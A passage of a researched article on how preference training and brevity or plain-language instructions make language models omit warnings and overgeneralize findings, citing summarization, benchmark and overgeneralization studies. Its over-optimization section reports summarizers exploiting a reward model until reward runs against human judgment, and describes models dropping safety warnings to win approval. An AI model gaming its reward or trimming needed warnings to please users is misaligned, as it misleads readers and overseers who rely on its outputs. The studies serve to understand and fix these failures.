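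The size of the penalty, β, also determines how far training can magnify a slight preference. If optimization ran to its end, the model would write each summary with a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write a version with the warning and a smoother version without it, and labelers pick the smoother one 52.5% of the time. It would take about 1,600 comparisons of such pairs to distinguish that from an even split. The reward gap is only 0.1, but at β = 0.05 the smoother version becomes $e^2$, or 7.4, times as likely as the one with the warning. At β = 0.02 it becomes 148 times as likely. Real training stops well short of this limit, and a reward model may not detect such a small gap, so the calculation doesn't predict how often warnings disappear. It does show that a model can learn to drop warnings even if labelers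 don't dislike them and only slightly prefer smoother text.

### Accuracy, coverage and length

Labelers preferred summaries from a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to the posters' own summaries in 61% of comparisons. The figure was 43% for a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate summaries. For the largest preference-trained model, with 6.7 billion parameters, it was about 65% even after an adjustment for length.

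Labelers also scored summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Accuracy meant how far the post contained the summary's statements, which is close to the support rate. The preference-trained models scored higher than the imitation-trained ones on all four, with the largest gain in coverage. The 6.7-billion-parameter model scored 7 for overall quality 45% of the time, against 20% for its starting model and 23% for the posters' own summaries.

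One of Stiennon and colleagues' examples is a short post by a 20-year-old man asking for tips for his first ever date, a bicycle trip to the beach. The starting model's summary mentioned a date at the beach but not that it was his first. After preference training, the model's summary included the first date, the cycling and the request for tips. In his own summary, the man called himself "terrified", although in the post he said he was nervous, excited and "a bit scared".

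So preference training doesn't necessarily make summaries less faithful, and in this experiment it apparently made them more faithful. But the conditions were favourable. The posts were at most 512 tokens long, so a labeler could check a summary in a minute or two. The researchers paid by the hour, trained the labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the least reliable ones. In the 2019 project, which had looser supervision, labelers gave high ratings to summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. With the new procedure, labelers agreed with researchers on 77% of a set of comparisons, slightly more often than researchers agreed with each other (73%). A user who rates the summary of a forty-page report has had no such training or supervision. The accuracy scores also came from labelers, and Hosking and colleagues later found that raters overlook more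 errors when a text sounds confident.

Some of the gain in coverage came from length. The preference-trained models wrote summaries near the maximum permitted length, and differences in length explain about a third of the 6.7-billion-parameter model's advantage over its starting model. The reward model favoured long summaries more than people did. When labelers improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. In this case, optimizing for approval encouraged longer summaries, and the 48-token cap prevented padding.

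The reward model's scores also depended on meaning. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that the wrong person had done something, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. It also scored summaries with small improvements by labelers above the unedited versions nearly as often as other people preferred them (82.8% against 84.1%). But swapping roles makes a summary false, and automatic judges find false statements more easily than omissions.

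### Optimizing the reward too hard

A reward model is trained on a limited set of comparisons, so a summarizer optimized against it can learn to produce texts that the reward model overrates. To see how soon this happens, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarizers against an early version of their reward model, with progressively weaker penalties for drifting from the model they started from, and asked labelers to compare the results with the reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, labelers liked the summaries less, and their preferences no longer matched the reward model's predictions. Eventually the reward was anti-correlated with human judgment, so higher-scoring summaries tended to be worse.

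ROUGE was a worse target than the reward models. In another test, the researchers generated several summaries of each post and kept the one with the highest score, increasing the number of candidates to optimize harder. Choosing by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner than choosing by the reward models did, and at a much lower level of quality. ROUGE was also no better than chance at comparing good summaries. It agreed with labelers about which summary was better in about 57% of pairs from the imitation-trained models, but in only about 50% of pairs from the preference-trained model.

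The labelers could detect over-optimization because the summaries had become visibly bad. Labelers comparing new summaries won't notice an omission in a fluent one unless they check the source. Stiennon and colleagues were not very worried about this risk for the summaries of their day, writing that an inaccurate summary of a news article is easy to notice because one only has to read the article. Paid labelers can be asked to do that, but users seldom do.

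### What raters agree on

Since labelers often disagree, a developer has to decide which comparisons to train on. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that this choice affects which qualities a reward model detects. They drew four sets of 2,000 comparisons from the Reddit data: the pairs on which labelers agreed most, the pairs on which they agreed least, pairs with a spread of agreement levels, and a random sample. They trained a reward model on each set and compared its scores with experts' ratings of news summaries.

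The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means two rankings agree on every pair and 0 means they are unrelated. Consistency is factual agreement with the source, and relevance is how well a summary selects important content.

| Comparisons used for training | Consistency | Relevance | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Random sample | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Spread of agreement | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
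| Low agreement | 0.29 | 0.09 | −0.13 |

The reward model trained on the spread of agreement was the best at predicting new human preferences, which is how developers usually choose a reward model. It was also the best at recognizing important content, but it tracked consistency less well than a version of ROUGE that counts shared word pairs, which reached 0.59. A developer who picked this reward model would be better able to detect what a summary covers but less able to detect whether it is true to its source.

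One plausible reason is that people agree most readily when one summary contains an obvious mistake, so a reward model trained on those pairs learns to penalize mistakes. Two sound summaries differ mainly in what they include and how they read, and people's tastes vary. But agreement can't be the whole explanation. Gooding and Mansoor note that their random sample had much the same mix of agreement as the deliberate spread, yet its correlation with consistency was twice as high. With only 2,000 comparisons in each set, chance may explain much of the difference. They also tested the summarizers trained with these rewards only by ROUGE, so it is unclear whether the differences between the reward models affected how faithful the summaries were.

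### Separating preferences from other kinds of training

Two further experiments help to show where losses of faithfulness come from. They often look like evidence that training a model to please people makes it less faithful, but neither used human preferences as the reward.

Fu, Xiong and Dong (2022), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Text Summarization*, trained a small summarizer in several ways on the same news articles. One version only imitated the reference summaries, and another also used reinforcement learning with ROUGE as the reward. On FactCC, a classifier that checks whether a summary is consistent with its article, the imitation-only version scored 82.7 and the reinforcement-trained version 75.1. On a second dataset of how-to guides, the scores were nearly the same, at 92.9 and 91.6.

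The reinforcement-trained summaries scored lower on news articles partly because they contained less copied text. In those summaries, 34% of four-word sequences were absent from the article, compared with 19% in the imitation-trained ones. Copied sentences are almost always consistent with their source, while rewording gives the model more chances to make a mistake and the classifier more chances to misjudge a correct paraphrase. The human reference summaries, which contained far more rewording, scored only 41.4. The reinforcement-trained summaries were also about a tenth longer and included 46% of the names and other entities in the references, up from 41%. By that rough measure they covered slightly more, although the source supported slightly less of what they said.

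Fu and colleagues' method learns its reward from the reference summaries. It adjusts the weights on four qualities, including rewording and length, until the model's output resembles the references. Its news summaries scored 57.2 on FactCC. They count this as an improvement in factuality because it is closer to the references' score, and because the method lost less consistency for a given amount of rewording. The argument about rewording is reasonable, but matching the references' low score is a poor goal if the references contain unsupported claims, which Maynez and colleagues found in the references of another news collection.

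Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dancing in Chains*, tested whether learning to follow instructions makes a model less faithful. They trained LLaMA-7B to answer questions from passages and summarize news, then trained it on about 257,000 examples of general instructions and good replies. After the second step, GPT-4's rating of how well the model followed instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.74. But the model's faithfulness on the tasks that called for full sentences, as scored by an entailment model, fell from 0.82 to 0.55, even though the prompts for those tasks told it not to include new information.

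The replies had also become longer, which gives a model more chances to make errors. Wu and colleagues therefore looked separately at replies no longer than the reference answer and at those more than 100 tokens longer. Faithfulness fell substantially in both groups, but more in the long one, so length explains only part of the loss.

A simpler explanation than a conflict between helpfulness and faithfulness is that the model lost a skill it had stopped practising. The researchers had removed summarization and other tasks with a source text from the instruction data, so nothing in the second round of training rewarded staying close to a source. Their own results with Vicuna-7B, a chat model built on LLaMA-7B, support this explanation:

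| Further training of the chat model | Faithfulness | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| Tasks with a source text only | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Both kinds of task, mixed | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Mixed, then 2,000 selected outputs | 0.92 | 0.77 |

Training on source-based tasks alone nearly doubled faithfulness but made the model much worse at general requests. Some of the improvement in faithfulness came from learning the prompt format. Mixing the two kinds of task preserved almost all of both abilities. The last row adds Wu and colleagues' RESET procedure. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and automatic judges score them for task performance and for either faithfulness or instruction following. The researchers then train the model further on the best answer to each prompt. They note that this resembles preference training, except that the scores come from automatic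 judges and explicitly include faithfulness.

The combined training should have reduced helpfulness or faithfulness far more if the two were fundamentally at odds. The result fits better with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument that optimization sacrifices whatever its objective leaves out. The score of 0.92 is probably somewhat too high, because the same entailment scorer selected the training examples and graded the result. The scorer also can't detect omissions, so the model might have raised its score just by saying less.

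These experiments don't support the claim that preference training in itself lowers faithfulness. Only one of them trained a summarizer on human preferences and then had people check its summaries against the source. It found that faithfulness improved, but its labelers had been told to care about accuracy. Faithfulness fell when the reward was word overlap or when the training data contained no source texts. All of these models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and current assistants go through many more stages of training, so the effect sizes don't carry over to them.

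### What developers say they want

Companies now publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, which give labelers and model judges something to reward besides their own taste. OpenAI revised its document, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as specific instructions. The new version has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

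"Faithfulness" here means faithfulness to the user's intent rather than to a source, and dropping the ibuprofen warning could suit one user's intent but go against another's. The Spec therefore makes the purpose of the rewrite central, as does Vendeville and colleagues' definition of loss. But a patient who pastes in a doctor's note and asks for "something simpler" may never mention being a patient.

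*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the revised Spec about the temptation to please. According to the passage, a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails in situations its users did not anticipate, so it should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences, without substituting its own judgment for the user's. For the kidney note, this would favour keeping the warning, since almost any patient who learned about it would want it included. It would also favour telling a user who insists on one sentence that a safety instruction won't fit.

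Under the Spec, models should be truthful about what they know, do and are uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A summarizer that followed this closely would disclose its omissions, since omitting things is part of what it does. OpenAI also retired most of the detailed style guidance and wants style to depend more on users' preferences. That should suit readers who want short, plain answers, but it will also give users' taste for brevity more influence over the text.

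Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz says it emphasizes character and virtue, while OpenAI's document sets out principles and rules of action. Emphasizing character presumably leaves the model more discretion over how to handle a particular warning. That could work well when the model identifies the reader correctly, but it gives outsiders less to check a summary against.

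Publishing a rule also doesn't guarantee that models follow it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". For earlier versions of the document, OpenAI measured overall compliance at 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those tests cover everything the Spec describes, including personality and tone, so a model could score well and still leave the ibuprofen warning out of a patient's summary.

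## Instructions to be brief or simple

The instruction in the prompt affects what a model leaves out, as does the model's training. Asgari and colleagues more than halved the major omissions in one set of clinical notes just by revising the prompt. A model that includes a fact under one prompt and omits it under another was evidently able to include it. In the clearest experiments that change only the instruction, models answered questions instead of rewriting a text, so the results are only indirect evidence about rewriting.

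### Short answers to misleading questions

*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 17 models repeat more misinformation when told to be brief. It used a collection of safety tests, also called Phare, from Giskard, a company that sells tools for testing AI systems. The questions came from satirical articles. One asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if a certain party won an election, although no such plan existed.

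Each model answered about 430 of these questions under neutral prompts, such as "Your task is to answer questions asked by the user", and about 446 under prompts that asked for a brief or concise answer, or one "in a few words". Le Jeune and colleagues used four wordings of each kind of prompt so that the result wouldn't depend on one odd phrasing. An answer passed if it didn't present the satirical claim as fact, so a model could either correct the question or reply that it knew of no such plan. Three language models judged each answer by majority vote.

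Eleven of the 17 models did significantly worse when told to be brief, with drops of up to 20%. They included GPT-4o and all three Claude models in the test. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no significant change, so the drop can't be explained by weaker models alone. Perhaps a model that already accepts false premises in its long answers has little room to get worse.

Model judges tend to favour long answers, which could have produced the same pattern. Le Jeune and colleagues therefore checked 100 verdicts by hand, 50 on brief answers and 50 on unrestricted ones, and found three errors in each group. A bias of several percentage points could go undetected in samples of that size, but one big enough to explain the largest drops probably would not.

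Dora (2025) suggests in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* that a short answer lacks the room to point out a false premise, explain the error and give the correct information. That can only be part of the reason, because "No country planned that" is four words long and would have passed. A request for a few words may also imply that the question has a short factual answer, such as the name of a country, which the model then supplies.

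In Phare, models answered questions without a source text, so their errors were failures of factuality rather than faithfulness, and the test didn't measure omissions. The finding may still carry over to summaries and simplifications, because a correction, like the ibuprofen warning in the kidney note, is something the user needs but didn't ask for, and a request for brevity gives the model a reason to skip it.

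The models are also old, and none was a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) reports that later models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro resisted misinformation little better than their predecessors. Instructions to be brief could plausibly still hurt these later models, but this finding doesn't test that.

### What plain language costs

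Asking for plain language can shorten an answer, even though the request doesn't mention length. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) had two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, answer 40 questions with and without an added instruction. GPT-4o then compared each pair of answers and scored both from 1 to 10 for comprehensiveness, meaning depth, detail and examples. The table shows how far the average score fell.

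| Added instruction | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Use a professional tone | −13% | −20% |
| Skip the opening pleasantries | −18% | −40% |
| Hedge claims, as a legal department might want | −26% | −27% |
| Use plain language | −33% | −50% |

The plain-language figures are best read as upper limits on the harm, because asking for plain language means asking for less technical detail, and a judge of comprehensiveness counts all the omitted detail as a loss. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues mark this result as partly confounded, and say that the other three instructions don't restrict depth, vocabulary, structure or length.

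The instruction about pleasantries is therefore better evidence of loss that the prompt didn't ask for. It banned only openers like "Certainly!", yet Qwen's answers shrank from 448 words to 113. The researchers think instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, teaches a few templates for good answers, and that the model gives a short reply when a prompt blocks the usual start of a template.

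They have some support for this from stranger instructions, such as avoiding commas or the word "the". Across eight such bans, the tuned Qwen model's answers became 48% less comprehensive, while the untuned model's became 7% more comprehensive. The tuned model's score had more room to drop, since its unrestricted answers averaged 9.0 points and the untuned model's averaged 5.8. But the contrast still suggests that training, and therefore the objective, is a cause.

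Lack of ability explains much less. Under two of the bans, Llama wrote about half as many words as it did without them. When it first answered freely and then rewrote the answer to obey the ban, with an instruction to stay comprehensive, it kept 96% of the length. Qwen went from 13% of its unrestricted length to 59%. The second step is a text transformation with the model's own answer as the source, so the result suggests that a model given a full text and told to preserve its content is much less likely to collapse into a short reply. Length is only a rough guide to coverage, though.

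Counting claims is a more direct measure, but the result is hard to interpret. GPT-4o listed the factual claims in a sample of unrestricted answers and found only 49.8% of them in the answers written under a ban. Some of the rest would have been missing anyway, because two unrestricted answers to an open question also include different facts. Answers without bullet points kept 89% of the length but only 58% of the claims, which looks more like a different selection of facts than a collapse in content.

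The size of the measured drop depended heavily on the judging method. When GPT-4o-mini compared Llama's restricted and free answers side by side, it scored the restricted ones 23.4% lower for comprehensiveness. When it rated each answer separately on several qualities, the average drop was 3.5%. Each sentence in the restricted answers was fine, so nothing looked wrong without the longer, free answer for comparison.

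### One meaning instead of several

Omissions in a simple answer are easier to spot when a dictionary lists what a full answer should contain. Ellinger, Anschütz and Groh (2025), in *Simplifications are Absolutists*, asked five models to define English nouns with several distinct meanings. GPT-4o mini's ordinary definition of "bat" covered the animal and the sports equipment, but its simple definition mentioned only the animal.

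The researchers counted an answer as complete if it gave every meaning in their reference dictionary, indicated that the word had other meanings, or asked which one the user meant. They used three prompts: a plain request for a definition, a request for one "in simple language", and "Explain 'word' like I am 5 years old." They then repeated each prompt with the added sentence "Keep in mind that some words have more than one meaning." The table gives the range across the five models.

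| Prompt | Flesch-Kincaid grade | Complete answers | Complete with the extra sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | 8.9–10.8 | 69–84% | 64–96% |
| In simple language | 7.2–8.8 | 22–44% | 42–78% |
| Like I am five | 4.0–5.5 | 1–16% | 30–59% |

GPT-4o mini's simple definitions were less than three grades easier to read than its ordinary ones, but the share of complete answers fell from 78% to 22%. The models gave the other meanings when the prompt didn't ask for simplicity, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the omissions. Adding one sentence to the prompt recovered much of the loss, which suggests that simple language has room for a second meaning.

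It is debatable whether a five-year-old who asks about bats needs to hear about both kinds. Ellinger and colleagues accept that a simple answer may give fewer meanings, but argue that it should then indicate that others exist. This seems a fair standard, since meeting it takes only a few words, and it would suit summaries too. A version of the kidney note that ended with "The original also contains a safety warning" would be a poor summary for a patient, but much safer than rewrite B, which doesn't mention the warning at all.

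Ellinger and colleagues also used preference training on Llama 3.1 8B, with 116 pairs of answers in which the preferred one was more complete. On words the model hadn't trained on, the share of its answers to the simple prompt that were complete rose from 50% to 76%. Most of this gain came from answers that acknowledged other meanings or asked for context. The average share of meanings covered rose by only three percentage points, to 61%, and the text became one grade level harder to read. The team didn't check whether the trained model hints at extra meanings for words that have only one.

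### Why brevity helps some answers and harms others

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result. Hakim gave 31 models 1,485 problems from five standard tests and found 115 on which small models outperformed large ones. On these problems, the large models often wrote at such length that they introduced errors. Hakim then gave seven of the models the same problems with a strict length limit, such as 50 words for a mathematics problem.

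The large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' fell by 3.1 points. Without the limit, small models had led by 13.1 points in mathematics and 27.3 points in science and engineering, but with it, large models led by 7.7 and 15.9 points.

This isn't evidence that brevity makes models more accurate in general. Hakim picked problems on which large models had done badly, so some improvement was likely under any new prompt. Hakim also calls the reduction in the gap an upper bound, because the chosen large models were especially prone to overthinking. The 115 problems are only 7.7% of the total, so a gain of 26.3 points on them would raise a model's overall accuracy by 2 points. A loss of 2.2 points on the other problems, on which Hakim didn't try the brief prompts, would cancel that gain.

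The different results can be explained by what the extra words contributed. The answer to a mathematics problem is a single number and the rest is working, so a model that has already found the number can only make the answer worse by continuing. In the Phare questions and the definitions, the extra words contained part of the answer, which was the correction or the second meaning. For the kidney note, the effect of brevity depends on the question. "Yes" fully answers whether the drug lowered hospital admissions, but no one-word answer is safe for a patient who asks what the note says.

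In one of Hakim's five tests, the model reads a passage and answers a yes-or-no question about it, which is closer to summarizing or simplifying than the other four tests are. The brief prompt did not narrow the gap between large and small models on this test. The gap went from 23.5 to 24.3 points. Hakim thinks this is because the model has to combine information from several sentences, and cutting the answer short interferes with that.

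Asking for a short text doesn't necessarily produce a simple one, or vice versa. In *Not too long do read*, five models were given five example summaries and a target length for each new one, but their summaries were harder to read than the abstracts. Researchers' own summaries averaged 25 words. Gemma 3's averaged 29, but the other four models' averages ranged from 43 to 153, partly because some outputs were repetitive.

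Even Gemma's summaries scored about four grades harder than the human ones (19.2 against 15.3). Its sentences averaged six words longer, which accounts for about 2.4 of those grades, and longer words account for the rest. The models also took more of their vocabulary from the abstracts than the researchers did. Keeping technical terms is an easy way to shorten a text, since each one says a lot in a word or two, but readers then have to know more of them.

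An instruction to be brief or simple is most likely to do harm when the reader needs something the instruction doesn't mention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument about attributes missing from an objective applies to prompts in much the same way. A user who asks only for few or easy words hasn't asked the model to keep the warning. Naming the kind of content at risk helps, as the sentence about multiple meanings did. A general request for accuracy may not work as well, because it doesn't name that content.

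A direct test would be to give the same model the same source, vary the instructions on length and plain language separately, and count how many of the facts a particular reader needs appear in each output. If this explanation is right, the model should omit few of those facts when asked for plain language with no length limit, omit many under a tight limit, and keep any fact named in the prompt in both cases.

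### Apple's notification summaries

A short length limit caused public harm when Apple built it into its phones. Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features, includes notification summaries, which group several notifications from one app and summarize them in one sentence (MacRumors, *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News*, 2025). The user doesn't write the instruction or choose the length, and may not have asked for a summary of that particular news.

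In late 2024 the feature produced false versions of several BBC headlines. One concerned a murder suspect, according to Gotechtor's *Apple Quietly Fixed a Feature That Sparked Outrage to Avoid Legal Backlash*. The BBC complained, and Apple promised an update that would make clear when its AI had summarized a notification. In January 2025 Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps but kept them for other apps.

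Headlines are a hard source to shorten, because an editor has already removed everything that could go. Merging several of them is harder still. Suppose a news app sends these three invented headlines, 18 words in all:

> Minister denies taking bribes from builder
>
> Builder jailed for six years over bribes
>
> Minister's brother dies in hospital

The table shows some ways to fit them into one line.

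| Summary | Words | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Minister denies bribes; builder jailed for six years; minister's brother dies | 11 | All three stories, all correct |
| Minister denies bribes; builder jailed; brother dies | 7 | The dead man now seems to be the builder's brother |
| Minister, builder jailed over bribes | 5 | The minister is in prison |
| Builder jailed over bribes | 4 | Correct, but two stories are missing |

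The easiest way to save words is to let two headlines share one. In the third summary, "minister" and "builder" share the verb "jailed", which asserts something that no headline reported. Words that show the status of a claim, such as "denies", are also tempting to cut, but without them an accusation reads as fact.

A summarizer can avoid false statements within a five-word limit, as the last line of the table shows. That line has a support rate of 1/1 but covers only one story in three, which defeats the purpose of an overview. A feature that must mention every notification in very few words therefore pushes the model towards merging them, and a small model running on a phone may not detect when merging changes the meaning.

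Apple brought the news summaries back in July 2025, in a test version of iOS 26. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* reports that users now chose separately whether to have them for news and entertainment apps. Apple warned them in red text that summarization "may change the meaning of original headlines" and that they should verify the information. Users could also report a bad summary. Summarized news also looked different from other summarized notifications, according to 9to5Mac's *Here's what Apple Intelligence summarized news notifications look like on iOS 26*.

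These changes made the risk easier to see, but readers still have to open every headline to verify the summary, which then saves them no time. If they don't, they are relying on text that Apple itself has warned about.

Apple has since improved the models. *Apple Intelligence finally got smart* (Lane, 2026) describes those in iOS 27, which Apple announced in June 2026, as a real step up. This is an opinion, not a measured error rate, and Lane was writing for a company that sells notification software. Better models should confuse the minister with the builder less often, but they still have to fit the news into very little space. According to Pushwoosh, another notification company, iOS 27 still condenses a notification to a line and sometimes doesn't show it at all.

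## Chatbot summaries of scientific studies

A chatbot's summary of a scientific study can leave out the words that limit a finding to certain people or conditions. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts and concluded that most of the models made broader claims than the studies' researchers had. How serious this is depends on what they counted as a broader claim.

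### How the coding worked

Peters and Chin-Yee coded a text as generalized if the sentences reporting a study's results included a generic claim, a present-tense claim or a recommendation, and as restricted otherwise.

A generic claim describes a whole category without a qualifier such as "many" or "75%". In one study of patients who had a hip or knee replaced because of osteoarthritis, aspirin led to more blood clots within 90 days than the drug enoxaparin. LLaMA 3.3 wrote the generic claim that enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots after these operations, and mentioned neither osteoarthritis nor the 90 days.

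Changing a finding from past to present tense broadens it because the sentence no longer refers only to the people in the study. According to one abstract, drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" extra heartbeats of a particular kind. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them.

A chatbot summary can turn a study's description of its findings into advice. One research team said only that its findings had "immediate implications for government communicators", but Claude 2 wrote in its summary that these communicators "should consider using more formal communication designs".

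By this definition, a summary overgeneralizes if it is generalized and its source is restricted. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader claim was true, and they did not look for other omissions. Rewrite B of the kidney note ("In adults over 65 with stage 3 kidney disease, the drug lowered hospital admissions") would therefore not count as an overgeneralization, although it lacks the ibuprofen warning. It would count as one if it said "lowers" instead of "lowered".

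### What the ten models did

The sources were 200 abstracts, half from medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from multidisciplinary ones such as *Nature*, and 100 full medical articles. For the abstracts, the researchers used three prompts: a simple request for a summary, a "systematic" prompt with instructions to take a deep breath and work step by step, and an "accuracy" prompt with instructions not to introduce inaccuracies. Two researchers coded the texts. A third, who didn't know which texts came from models, coded 100 of them and mostly agreed with the first two (kappa between 0.79 and 0.95).

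Twenty of the 100 medical abstracts had a generalized conclusion. The table shows how many more of each model's 100 summaries had one.

| Model | Simple prompt | Systematic prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | +69 | +56 | +73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | +45 | +55 | +60 |
| DeepSeek | +26 | +48 | +67 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | +30 | +30 | +36 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +14 | +17 | +26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +11 | +19 | +4 |

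Four other models received only the simple prompt. There were 31 more generalized summaries than generalized abstracts for LLaMA 2, 21 more for ChatGPT-4.5 and 20 more for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but one fewer for Claude 2.

The often-quoted range of 26% to 73% for the worst models therefore runs from DeepSeek with the simple prompt to LLaMA 3.3 with the accuracy prompt. The top figure is more extreme than it looks because only 80 of the abstracts were restricted, and LLaMA 3.3 broadened 73 of them.

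Asking chatbots for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a generalized summary. DeepSeek had by far the largest increase, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced fewer generalized summaries when asked for accuracy. Peters and Chin-Yee compare the effect to telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test this explanation. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a generalized summary by 76%.

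They also report that newer models did worse. The odds of generalizing were 2.6 times as high for LLaMA 2 as for the abstracts, and 39 times as high for LLaMA 3.3. That comparison exaggerates the change, because LLaMA 2 also summarized the 100 multidisciplinary abstracts, and it could broaden few of them because 88 were already generalized. On the medical abstracts alone, LLaMA 2 produced 31 more generalized summaries than there were generalized abstracts, and LLaMA 3.3 produced 69 more, which is still a large change. The GPT models got worse up to ChatGPT-4o, but ChatGPT-4.5 did better. None of the Claude models differed significantly from the abstracts, but the difference rose with each version, from −1 to 11 to 20.

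### Is the present tense a mistake?

Peters and Chin-Yee list how often each kind of change occurred for the four older models. In all eight combinations of model and prompt, the number of summaries that became generalized equals the number that moved from the past to the present tense, presumably because generic claims are in the present tense by definition and advice nearly always is. The headline percentages therefore in effect measure how often the tense changed.

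The headline figures count a summary as one overgeneralization whether its changes look harmless or would matter to a doctor. DeepSeek's summary of a study of weight-loss surgery kept the patient group and the comparison with patients who had no surgery, and mainly changed "was associated" to "is associated", which looks harmless. The changes were more serious in LLaMA 3.3's summary of a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide. The trial concluded that two weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It left out the doses, the period, the placebo and the lack of effect on body mass index, and added a claim about safety that the conclusion didn't make.

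Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that the study cannot separate exaggeration from reasonable inference. Readers often want a summary to explain what a finding means, which requires some generalizing. This objection seems right about the percentages, but it doesn't justify the dulaglutide summary. Grawitch also argues that abstracts are unusually cautious, so almost any summary would look broad by comparison, and that researchers generalize more freely in their discussion sections.

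The second argument is weaker. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate how strongly articles in eight journals stated their main result in each section. In all but the humanities and social science journals, six of the eight, articles stated the result less strongly in the discussion than in the abstract. These are one model's ratings of one publisher's journals, and a strong claim isn't always a broad one. But the ratings suggest that a chatbot with access only to the abstract may start from an overconfident version of the result.

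Whether tense matters also depends on how people read it. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people to rate 18 findings from psychology and medicine. Each finding appeared as a generic ("Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), in the past tense, or hedged with "might" or "the study suggests". They also put the questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, in 50 runs each. The table shows how ratings of the generic version differed from laypeople's on a five-point scale.

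| Group | How widely the finding applies | How credible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

So a scientist who writes a generic claim may mean something narrower than a lay reader understands, and a chatbot rates the claim as broader still. But a model's ratings don't show how it will write, and 50 runs of one model aren't equivalent to responses from 50 different people.

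Psychologists and biomedical researchers judged past-tense findings to apply much less widely than generic ones, but laypeople rated them only somewhat lower. This weakens Peters and Chin-Yee's recommendation that developers make chatbots report results in the past tense. Following it would lower chatbots' scores on their measure of overgeneralization, but lay readers would probably gain more from being told whom the researchers studied and for how long.

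### Beside experts' own summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of the 100 full articles with expert summaries of the same articles from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a service for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more generalized than the articles. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. This ratio varied widely by model, and the regression coefficients imply about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo used through its developer interface, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek.

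Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that chatbots were "five times more likely" to oversimplify, but the study's figure of 4.85 was a ratio of odds. If 20% of human summaries were generalized, odds 4.85 times as high would mean that 55% of the models' summaries were, which is less than three times as many. *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, an announcement from Peters's employer, Utrecht University, puts the share of "inaccurate conclusions" at up to 73%. This also overgeneralizes, because the study never tested whether the conclusions were accurate.

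The experts' restraint is evidence that a writer can shorten a study without broadening its findings. But the experts were specialists writing for doctors, who need to know which patients a result applies to. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that a university press office might have broadened the findings more, and that they didn't tell the models to write as experts.

In a more recent comparison, *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026), ten specialists each answered a clinical question in 200 to 300 words with references. Three models, Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, answered the same questions using abstracts that a program had retrieved from the medical database PubMed. Each specialist then scored all four answers to five questions that colleagues had answered, without knowing which one a human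 had written.

| Average score out of 10 | Specialists | Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 9.14 | 9.12 | 8.16 | 8.56 |
| Completeness | 8.86 | 8.40 | 8.26 | 7.86 |
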